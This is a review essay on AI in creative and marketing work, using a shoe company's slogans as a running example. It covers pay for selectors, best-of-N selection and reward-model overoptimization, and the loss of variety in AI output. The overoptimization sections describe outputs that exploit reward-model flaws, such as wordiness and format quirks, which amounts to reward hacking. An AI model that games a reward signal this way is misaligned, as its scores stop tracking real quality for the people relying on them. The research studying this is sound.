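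Finally, evaluators may not need experience of production. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, points out that film critics don't operate cameras and wine critics rate wines they could not make. It distinguishes work whose quality is fully visible in the finished product from work whose quality also depends on how it was made. A reader can see whether a slogan is clumsy, but not whether the claim "fewer injuries" rests on a proper trial. For both kinds of work, the paper's question is whether people can learn to evaluate it from examples and records, or only by producing it. Evaluation skills should decline where only production teaches them, and even there a modest amount of practice may be enough to maintain them.

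### The value of selection and the selector's pay

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker's wage equals the value the worker produces. In their model, if people differ enough in implementation skill, better tools first narrow pay gaps by making up for weak implementation, then widen them because differences in judgment matter more. But when one selector can serve many buyers, the value of selection and the pay for it can move in opposite directions.

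In the earlier example, a creative director who raised ρ by 0.1 added $1,500 of value for a company with ten slogans and $3,200 for a company with a thousand. If a model can deliver the same improvement for two cents a slogan, or $20 for the thousand, no company will pay a director more than $20 for it, even though the improvement has become more than twice as valuable. If a hundred companies each employed a director only for this purpose, all hundred directors could lose their jobs while the total value of the improvement rose from $150,000 to $320,000.

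Who receives that value depends on competition. A company with the only good model could charge almost $3,200 per campaign. If several vendors had equally good models, the price would fall towards $20 and the buyers would keep most of the gain. A famous human selector can also serve many clients, but only as many as the selector has time to read for.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that wage premiums depend on scarcity, and AI can make competent workers less scarce even if employment doesn't fall. Catalini and colleagues expect pay for any measurable task to fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the task used to require. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026),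 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work on one platform earn on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This suggests that their expertise is scarce today, but one would also expect such a premium while they are training their replacements.

Experts are harder to replace when their knowledge is specific to one company, such as what its most loyal runners would find embarrassing. Responsibility may also protect some jobs. Gan assumes that people will keep doing part of the evaluation however capable AI becomes, because somebody must certify the work and accept liability. But one person might be able to do that for a very large number of slogans.

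### What data could contradict

| Model | Prediction | Contrary finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues on cognitive tools | Among people with equal implementation skill, those who are best at spotting improvements gain most from AI | They gain no more than others |
| Agrawal, McHale and Oettl on science | Faster design makes well-chosen questions more valuable, and people remain better at choosing them | Automated teams choose questions equally well |
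| Discernment gap | With the same staff and little automated checking, more output means that a smaller share gets a careful review | Careful review keeps pace |
| Hill on cheap evaluation | Where there is unmet demand, a large fall in the full cost of evaluation leads companies to evaluate much more | They evaluate the same amount and keep the savings |
| Cao on erosion | Where inspection stops paying, skilled work loses its price premium and the producers with the highest costs leave first | The premium survives without inspection |
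| *Can You Judge without Doing?* | Evaluation skills decline mainly where only production teaches them | They decline equally everywhere |
| Gan on practice | Later generations of senior staff, who had less practice, evaluate less well | They evaluate as well as earlier generations |

Figures on jobs and pay cannot settle most of this. For example, a shortage of senior evaluators would follow from any model in which juniors later become seniors. Gan points out that only a decline in skill per senior would show that lost practice was the cause. Checking this will take a long time, because the number of seniors starts to fall only when the smaller generation of juniors reaches seniority. In Gan's illustrative scenario, where 3.3% of seniors leave each year, half of the eventual decline then takes about another 21 years.

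## Machine-learning experiments with best-of-N selection

If ρ is positive and constant, the expected gain ρσM(N) keeps rising with N. Machine-learning researchers can test this on language models. They give a model a prompt, independently generate N responses with enough randomness that they differ, and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Then they check how good that response really is.

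Best-of-N selection does not change the language model, whereas in reinforcement learning researchers use the scores to train it. Researchers usually build the reward model from another language model, which they modify to output a single score instead of the next word. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked the better one. They commonly assume that response A beats response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(b − a)), where a and b are their scores, so a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.

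### How far selection moves the output

If a slogan scores higher than a share u of everything the language model might write, best-of-N selection is N × u^(N−1) times as likely to produce it as a single draw is. With N = 1,000, the highest-scoring slogan the model could write becomes 1,000 times more likely, but one at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely, because at least one of the other 999 slogans nearly always scores higher.

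The average logarithm of this ratio, taken over the winners, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9, so a typical winner is about 370 (e^5.9) times as likely to come from the selection as from a single draw. Doubling N adds only about 0.7 to the divergence. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so the divergence measures how strongly the marketer selects but not how well.

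### True quality rises and then falls

Measuring how quality changes with N would take an enormous number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. The researchers defined this "gold" model's scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. Then they selected responses by a smaller model's score and checked the gold score of each selected response. The responses came from GPT-3 models, which are primitive by today's standards.

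The gold score first rose with N, then peaked and fell, although the small model's score kept rising. This is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that fitted best was

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial slope and β measures how quickly the curve bends down. If ρ were constant, β would be close to zero. The peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at N = 100, for example, selection would become worse than a random draw only beyond about five million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

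Random errors that are normally distributed and unrelated to quality cannot explain the fall. They cause the winner's curse, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection picks responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may favor length itself, and the highest-scoring response out of thousands will then be long-winded. A reward model for slogans could likewise favor exclamation marks.

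Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger generator gained less from selection because its responses were already better, but it did not overoptimize more than a smaller one.

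Later experiments found similar patterns with newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training methods without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gain at any N grew roughly with √(ln M). For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. Growth with ln M fitted almost equally well, so the sharply diminishing returns are more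 certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, and p, between 0 and 1, reflects how relevant the comparisons are to the prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a company that makes ever more slogans without collecting more feedback will stop gaining. More feedback raises the limit slowly. If p = 1 and K is large enough, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

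### When the top score is mostly error

Extreme errors are the ones that matter for best-of-N. Suppose a reward model measures slogan quality perfectly, except that a bug adds ten standard deviations to the score of one slogan in a thousand, chosen at random. The correlation between score and quality is 0.95, so the reward model would easily pass an ordinary validity check.

| Slogans | Gain predicted from ρ = 0.95 | Actual expected gain |
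|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47σ | 1.52σ |
| 100 | 2.39σ | 2.27σ |
| 1,000 | 3.09σ | 1.37σ |

A batch of ten almost never contains an affected slogan, but 63% of batches of a thousand contain at least one, and an affected slogan practically always wins, whatever its quality.

In this example the bug always adds the same amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors of varying size. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an error independent of it, and ask what quality to expect when the score is above a threshold t. Suppose X has a heavy tail, meaning its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as t rises, the error accounts for nearly all of a top score. Since the error is unrelated to quality, the expected quality of the top scorers falls back to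 what it would be without selection.

If the error's tail is light enough, as it is for a normal distribution, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality instead rises without limit as the batch grows. The size of ordinary errors does not affect either result, so a noisy score with light tails can be safer for large batches than a usually precise score with rare, enormous errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Sampling can miss very rare errors, so they also searched directly for strings that would score highly. The strings they found were so improbable and scored so modestly that a language model would have gained almost nothing by producing them.

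But light tails guarantee a good outcome only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they probably aren't. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay analysing the same model, called independence implausible because people usually worry about scores that behave differently in different domains.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

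Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) do not make this assumption in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They study problems with correct answers and treat the scores of right and wrong answers as two separate distributions. Selection succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose half of all answers are right and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Among 20 answers, the best of the ten right ones scores about 3 + 1.54 = 4.5, and the best of the ten wrong ones about 2 × 1.54 = 3.1. Among 2,000 answers, these scores rise to about 3 + 3.24 = 6.2 and 2 × 3.24 = 6.5, so the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Overoptimization therefore does not require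 heavy-tailed distributions.

In general, the averages determine what happens when N is small and the upper tails determine what happens when it is large. This gives four phases:

| Higher average score | Thicker upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
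| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls |

For normal distributions in the third phase, Yano and colleagues estimate when the top wrong score catches up with the top right one:

n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² ÷ 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)

This is a rough guide. In the example above it gives 90 answers, although the average top scores do not cross until about 900. (Accuracy starts falling well before they cross.)

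Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. They found that in 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a wider spread of scores, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as the number of answers grows.

Much of the harm from overoptimization did not appear in the overall averages. When the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B selected from 8,192 answers instead of 32, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% to 39.5%, but accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

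Yano and colleagues use their formula to decide when to stop generating. As scores arrive, a program fits two normal curves to them and treats the curve with the higher average as that of the right answers. It generates at least 32 answers, then stops when the formula predicts that wrong answers have caught up. With the same Skywork model and a budget of 8,192, this raised accuracy on the affected problems from 4.9% to 8.6%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged and cut the cost by 28%. Always stopping at 32 answers would have given higher accuracy on the affected problems. So far the rule looks more useful for saving money than for preventing overoptimization.

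### More cautious selection

Another remedy is to mark down responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues call their version of this "caution". They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The network does this well for responses like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. They then choose the response with the highest value of

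score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it there and on two harder benchmarks, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Accuracy: best at any N → at N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
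| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so the reward model made selection worse there. In one example, the reward model had ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from choosing properly formatted answers rather than better-reasoned ones.

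Yu and colleagues say that an earlier method, which keeps the selected answers close to the generator's usual output, also prevents the decline but rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Yano and colleagues mention HedgeTune, which uses validation data to adjust how strictly it selects, and Best-of-Tails, which selects more cautiously when scores have heavy tails.

Caution has an obvious drawback in advertising, because a slogan that looks like other slogans may be a poor one, even though a mathematics answer that looks like other answers is usually a safe choice. The penalty doesn't distinguish a strange slogan that exploits the reward model from one that is brilliant. A marketer who used it would probably get fewer terrible slogans but also fewer surprising ones.

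### Exact checkers and imperfect verifiers

Some signals can't be gamed in these ways. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so anyone who wants a valid proof of a given statement can generate as many attempts as their computing resources allow. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts contain at least one success with a probability of 99.4%, and the checker will identify it. Each further attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by 5%. Yano and colleagues show that with a learned score the chance of failure typically falls much more slowly, even when the scores of right answers have the thicker tail.

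Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are less reliable because a faulty program can pass every test that somebody thought to write. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse such imperfect verifiers. They describe a verifier by how often it accepts right answers (the true positive rate) and wrong ones (the false positive rate). If a share s of all answers is right and the user keeps generating until the verifier accepts one, then

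share accepted = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate

The average number of attempts needed to get an accepted program is one divided by the share of programs that the tests accept. Suppose 5% of programs are correct, and the tests pass 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. The tests accept 14% of programs, so the user needs about seven attempts, but only 32% of accepted programs are correct. If the tests passed only 1% of incorrect programs, the user would need about 18 attempts, and 83% of accepted programs would be correct. When correct programs are rare, false positives matter much more than false negatives.

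Without better tests, more attempts would leave the 32% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues call this plateau the saturation regime. A pass-or-fail check gives every passing program the same score, so wrong programs can't outrank correct ones. If the user chooses at random among the programs that pass, accuracy therefore levels off instead of falling.

For long outputs, developers often use process verifiers, which judge a text while the model is still writing it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that tiny errors in these judgments can add up. In the paper's example, a model should write random strings of the letters *a* and *b*, but the verifier slightly overrates any partial string that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 5%, each letter is an *a* with a probability of 51.2% instead of 50%. This difference is too small to notice in eight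 letters, but a string of 10,000 letters has on average 122 too many *a*s, which is more than twice the standard deviation.

To address this, they let the program backtrack, sometimes deleting what it has written and trying again. This worked better than simpler ways of following the verifier in their tests, which included bracket puzzles and writing test cases for Python programs. The problem should matter more for a film script than for a slogan.

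### Auditing a verifier as the generator improves

Verifiers also need testing, and the test results can be misleading when the generator improves. Suppose a slogan succeeds only if it fits on a banner and is persuasive, but one verifier checks only whether it fits. The company measures this verifier's AUC on new slogans, which is the chance that a random successful slogan gets a higher score than a random failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

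When many slogans are too long for the banner, a verifier that checks length easily separates failures from successes. Once the language model has learned the length limit, nearly all failures fit but persuade nobody. Even a perfect length verifier gives these the same score as the successes, so its AUC falls towards 0.5.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give a formula for this:

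AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

Here q is the share of failures that meet the verifier's own condition. A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from the failures it should catch, and A_cross measures how well it separates successes from the other failures. For a perfect verifier, A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5, so its AUC is 1 − q/2.

In an experiment with GSM8K, an answer counted as successful only if it was correct and in the required format. Training raised the share of successful answers from 30% to 65%, while the AUC of the format verifier fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though it could still recognise answers in the wrong format almost perfectly.

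A company that trusts such an audit may replace a good verifier with a worse one. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on texts labelled by emotion, where a text counted as a success only if it showed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A verifier trained to detect only annoyance did so with an AUC of 0.68, while one that mixed in signs of gratitude reached 0.57. When audited against overall success, the first scored 0.44 and the second 0.68.

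Retraining a verifier on the generator's latest output can weaken it further, because that output contains few examples of the failure the verifier is supposed to catch. In experiments with electrocardiogram data, retraining on overall success made the verifier worse at its own task on output that did not come from the current generator, and more of the selected outputs broke the rules. To avoid this, the shoe company should test its length verifier on slogans that are too long and keep a supply of them for retraining. The problem does not arise if the company already tests each verifier directly on its own condition.

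### From checkable answers to matters of taste

Most of these experiments use problems with right answers or a gold model that gives every response one fixed score. Slogans have neither, because two runners can rank the same pair of slogans in opposite orders without either being mistaken. The point at which quality starts to fall may therefore depend on who is judging. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences for future work, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for future work.

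The gold-model experiments may also understate the problem. The gold model and the smaller models that Gao and colleagues trained were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share blind spots, and the gold model would score any shared mistakes as quality. The experiments also can't measure any gap between what people mark as better and what they want. The Meta model's top-ranked email did poorly, which is consistent with overoptimization, but a single email could have done badly by chance.

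None of these experiments tested a human selector. A person would probably reject some of the absurd responses that get selected because of flaws in a reward model. But people get tired and have other weaknesses, such as a liking for fluent prose, so the N at which a reward model fails is a poor guide to how many slogans a creative director can judge well.

The experiments also use a fixed standard for what counts as a good answer. Unlike a correct answer, a slogan loses value when three rivals use the same model and print something similar. A creative director may also realise after reading 300 slogans that the brief was wrong and that runners would rather hear about their knees than their speed. A reward model in these experiments would keep scoring the remaining 700 by the old criterion.

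## Experiments on the variety of AI-assisted work

A marketer with a thousand near-identical slogans has little to choose from, even with a reliable way to pick the best. Several experiments have tested whether AI makes the works in a set more alike. Their results depend partly on how they measure variety.

### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measure is the share of unique ideas. If readers sort a thousand slogans by theme and find 200 themes, the share is 20%. It usually falls as a batch grows, because later slogans repeat earlier ones, so researchers should compare batches of equal size. The share also ignores how unevenly slogans are spread over the themes. The effective number of ideas takes this into account:

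effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of slogans on a given theme, and the sum runs over all themes. If 90% of the slogans are about "going further" and ten other themes have 1% each, the batch contains eleven themes, but its effective number is only 1.7. It is therefore less varied than a batch split evenly between two themes.

Sorting texts by hand is slow, so most researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity, which compares two of these lists, is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and around 0 for unrelated ones. Terwiesch and colleagues define the diversity of a set as one minus the average similarity of all its pairs. In their data, an adjustable book holder is close to a laptop riser and far from a strap for carrying water bottles.

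A thousand slogans from one prompt are typically as similar to each other, on average, as a hundred. Coverage, however, can only improve as a batch grows. To measure it, researchers take a reference set, such as ideas from people, and calculate how far each idea in it is from the nearest AI idea.

Terwiesch and colleagues separately measured the novelty of each idea by asking potential customers how novel it was compared with products they had seen.

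### Product ideas from students and GPT-4

Terwiesch and colleagues randomly drew 200 ideas from those of 50 MBA students who had taken a product design course in 2021, before chatbots were common. The task was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers then had GPT-4 produce another 200 ideas from the same instructions. For half of these, the prompt also included six ideas that had done well in earlier courses.

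College-age Americans then said how likely they were to buy each product. The researchers converted the answers to percentages, from 0% for "definitely would not purchase" to 100% for "definitely would purchase". About 20 people rated each idea.

| | Students | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
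| Ideas among the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity of pairs | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, so an AI idea was seven times as likely as a student idea to reach the top 10%. The AI ideas were only slightly less novel than the student ideas, but nearly twice as similar to each other. Wording explains little of the gap in diversity, because 80 to 90% of it remained after a language model rephrased all 400 ideas.

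The spread of purchase intent was about the same for students and GPT-4, so ideas that were more alike in meaning were not noticeably more alike in quality. This matters for best-of-N selection because the √(1−r) penalty depends on similarity in quality. The students explored areas that GPT-4 missed, but the further a student idea was from the nearest AI idea, the fewer people wanted to buy it. Purchase intent measures only what people say they would buy, and it may undervalue products that take time to get used to.

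Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed three earlier studies and found that AI ideas were more alike than people's in all of them. The gap was smallest for GPT-3's suggestions of new uses for everyday objects, where average similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.17 for people. When GPT-4 had to find unmet needs for businesses that reuse materials, similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the prompt, compared with 0.25 for people.

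### Ways to get more varied ideas

The GPT-4 in these tests was the March 2023 version. Most of the newer models tested produced more varied ideas, although the newest dated from February 2025 and is now old. But the reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, scored lower for variety than the original GPT-4 because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organizers.

The researchers also tried different ways of producing 100 ideas, mostly with GPT-4o from August 2024:

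| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, revising short drafts to make them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets in the prompt | 0.686 |
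| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Personas such as a nursing student who works night shifts gave the model a different starting point each time. A marketer could do the same with a beginner who hates running or a retired marathon champion. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding similar features, particularly scents. These tests measured only diversity, so they don't show whether customers would like the more varied ideas as much as the less varied ones.

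The worst method was to start a new session for every idea, because each session tends to return the same answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe (2026)* examined prompts where a model should have chosen evenly among several options, and over 94% of separate calls gave the same one. A model that lists its ideas in one session can at least take account of the earlier ones.

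*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several answers along with the probability of each. In its experiments, this produced poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this method no better than asking for all possible answers.

### Whether quantity buys variety back

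Terwiesch and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's ideas covered the 200 student ideas. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling at that point. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

Generating more ideas therefore restores some variety, and the researchers recommend it as a cheap strategy. But ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only an eighth. Testing the extra 900 ideas at $20 each would cost $18,000. Screening them with a cheap model score could reduce that bill, but it might discard the unusual ideas that the larger batch was meant to provide.

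The benefit of generating more answers also depends on the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many acceptable answers. With one prompt, the model covered 93% of these answers after 100 attempts and 94% after 1,000. With a less effective prompt, coverage rose from 76% to 91%. Varying the prompt seems a better first step than generating ten times as many answers.

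### Stories written with AI

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on people who write with AI. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

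Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a test of creative thinking gained the most, and those who had scored high gained little.

The stories also became more alike. Access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the other stories by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and access to five ideas raised it by 0.7. The changes are small, but the scores of stories by unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by people with access to AI were about 5% more similar to AI ideas, which suggests that the writers anchored on what they had read.

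The writers had no financial incentive to be original. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that people might produce less similar work if they had more to gain from being different. An advertising agency has more to gain from originality than a volunteer in a short online task.

### Whether different models give the same answers

A marketer who tries several models to avoid one model's repetition may still get similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o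 used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much this proves. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of around 0.1, as their baseline. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original data, even with a setting intended to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

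Newer models still give answers with little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The researchers also tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions, so nobody knows how often people would choose a river.

They also varied the prompt, for example by asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective prompts. The effective number of ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

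Pooling worked better for product ideas. The diversity scores from Terwiesch and colleagues imply that two ideas from different companies' models were on average about 0.77 apart, the same as two student ideas. One likely reason is that those models wrote ideas in batches of 100, whereas Jiang and colleagues collected separate answers. Collecting separate answers was also the method that gave GPT-4o its lowest diversity score. A marketer who asks four models for one slogan each may get four nearly identical slogans, but asking each for a long list could still produce four quite different lists.

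### How selection narrows what a model writes

Language models first learn to continue ordinary text. Developers then train them to be useful assistants, partly on people's choices between answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this step makes models repetitive because people prefer familiar text.

To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. It used the probability that a model assigned to each answer before assistant training as a measure of how typical the answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. If two answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities as follows:

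new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

α measures how much raters favor typical text, and β how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Suppose a model writes about speed in 50% of its slogans, injury in 30% and price in 20%, and all three themes are equally good. If γ is 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. A slight preference for the familiar has turned the most common theme into the usual one, although it is no better than the others. More ratings would not help if the raters share this preference, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also points out. That paper adds that the loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

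Models also lose diversity for reasons other than preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model. One version lost 62% of its diversity when it learned to reason by imitating answers from just two other models. Another version recovered some diversity when it went on to learn from a wider range of sources, but lost it again when it trained on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

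Less variety can come with better work. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 before assistant training to about 2.6 after it. The stories written after training used more varied wording but were closer in meaning. Another language model judged them better in over 97% of comparisons with the earlier stories, but it may favor typical stories.

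The narrowing can build up if developers train new models on the selected output of old ones. Suppose half of a model's slogans are about speed and half about injury, and raters choose speed 60% of the time when they compare one of each. The developers pair the slogans at random, keep the one raters prefer from each pair, and train the next model only on the slogans they kept. The share about speed rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. If half of the training data in each round comes from the original even mix, the share settles at about 55%.

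Research on models that learn from their own output finds a similar difference even without a preference for one theme. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variety eventually disappears if generated data replaces all the real data in every round, but adding it to the real data can keep the model stable. A shoe company that trains a model on its own winning slogans should therefore keep older human-written slogans in the training data.

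### Images and design contests

Designers copied each other long before image generators existed. In an open contest, where entrants can see the leading designs, the average entry is better but less original than in a blind contest, where they can't. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the loss of originality to design fixation, in which people remember and reproduce a successful design's surface features, such as its colors or drawing style, instead of learning why it works.

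To keep entrants from all copying the same picture, Wu and colleagues (2026) show them AI-generated variants of the leading designs. Each variant keeps core elements, such as the motif and composition, but changes how they look. Entrants can then still learn what makes a design successful. The remedy could fail if the variants come from one image generator and share a recognizable style, because entrants might copy that style instead.

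Image generators can also cause fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants saw an example of an avatar and then sketched their own with help from AI images. Of 468 AI images, 44% showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Sketches tended to share more features with the example when the latest AI images did too, with a correlation of 0.56 over 82 sketches. The correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because participants who were already attached to the example may have asked for images like it.

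*DesignTaste* (2026) compared six AI design models with award-winning work. On posters, every model scored higher than the award winners for visual organization but lower for originality, where the models scored 6.2 to 7.1 out of 10 and the award winners scored 7.7. One model, ArtArk, beat the award winners overall when originality counted for 30% of the score but lost when it counted for more than about 43%, so the winner depended on a judgment about how much originality should count. Each work was scored individually, so six posters that look original could still resemble each other.

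Evidence from working artists is more encouraging. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025) found that artists who adopted image generators contributed novel ideas faster than those who did not. At first, a small group of Midjourney users produced most of these ideas, but a wider range of people contributed them after open-source generators appeared. Artists choose whether to adopt a tool, so adopters may have been more inventive to begin with.

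### When lost variety harms buyers

A company that needs one good product idea values variety only as a means of finding it. GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students', but a company choosing by purchase intent would still have done better with GPT-4. Some losses of variety are good. When Karouzos and colleagues tested models on basic Python problems, more than half of the lost variety came from incorrect programs disappearing. Originality is also unnecessary in routine text such as a returns policy.

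Variety is worth more when buyers differ and the seller can offer them different things. Suppose a third of runners care most about injury, a third about speed and a third about price. A slogan gets a click rate of 1.3% from runners who care about its theme and 0.9% from the rest. If all thousand slogans are about speed, the best one averages 1.03%. With all three themes, the company can show each group its own slogan and get 1.3%, about a quarter more clicks. If it has to print the same slogan on every box, the extra themes don't help. Similar images would therefore hurt a stock-image library, which serves many different customers, more than a company that needs one picture.

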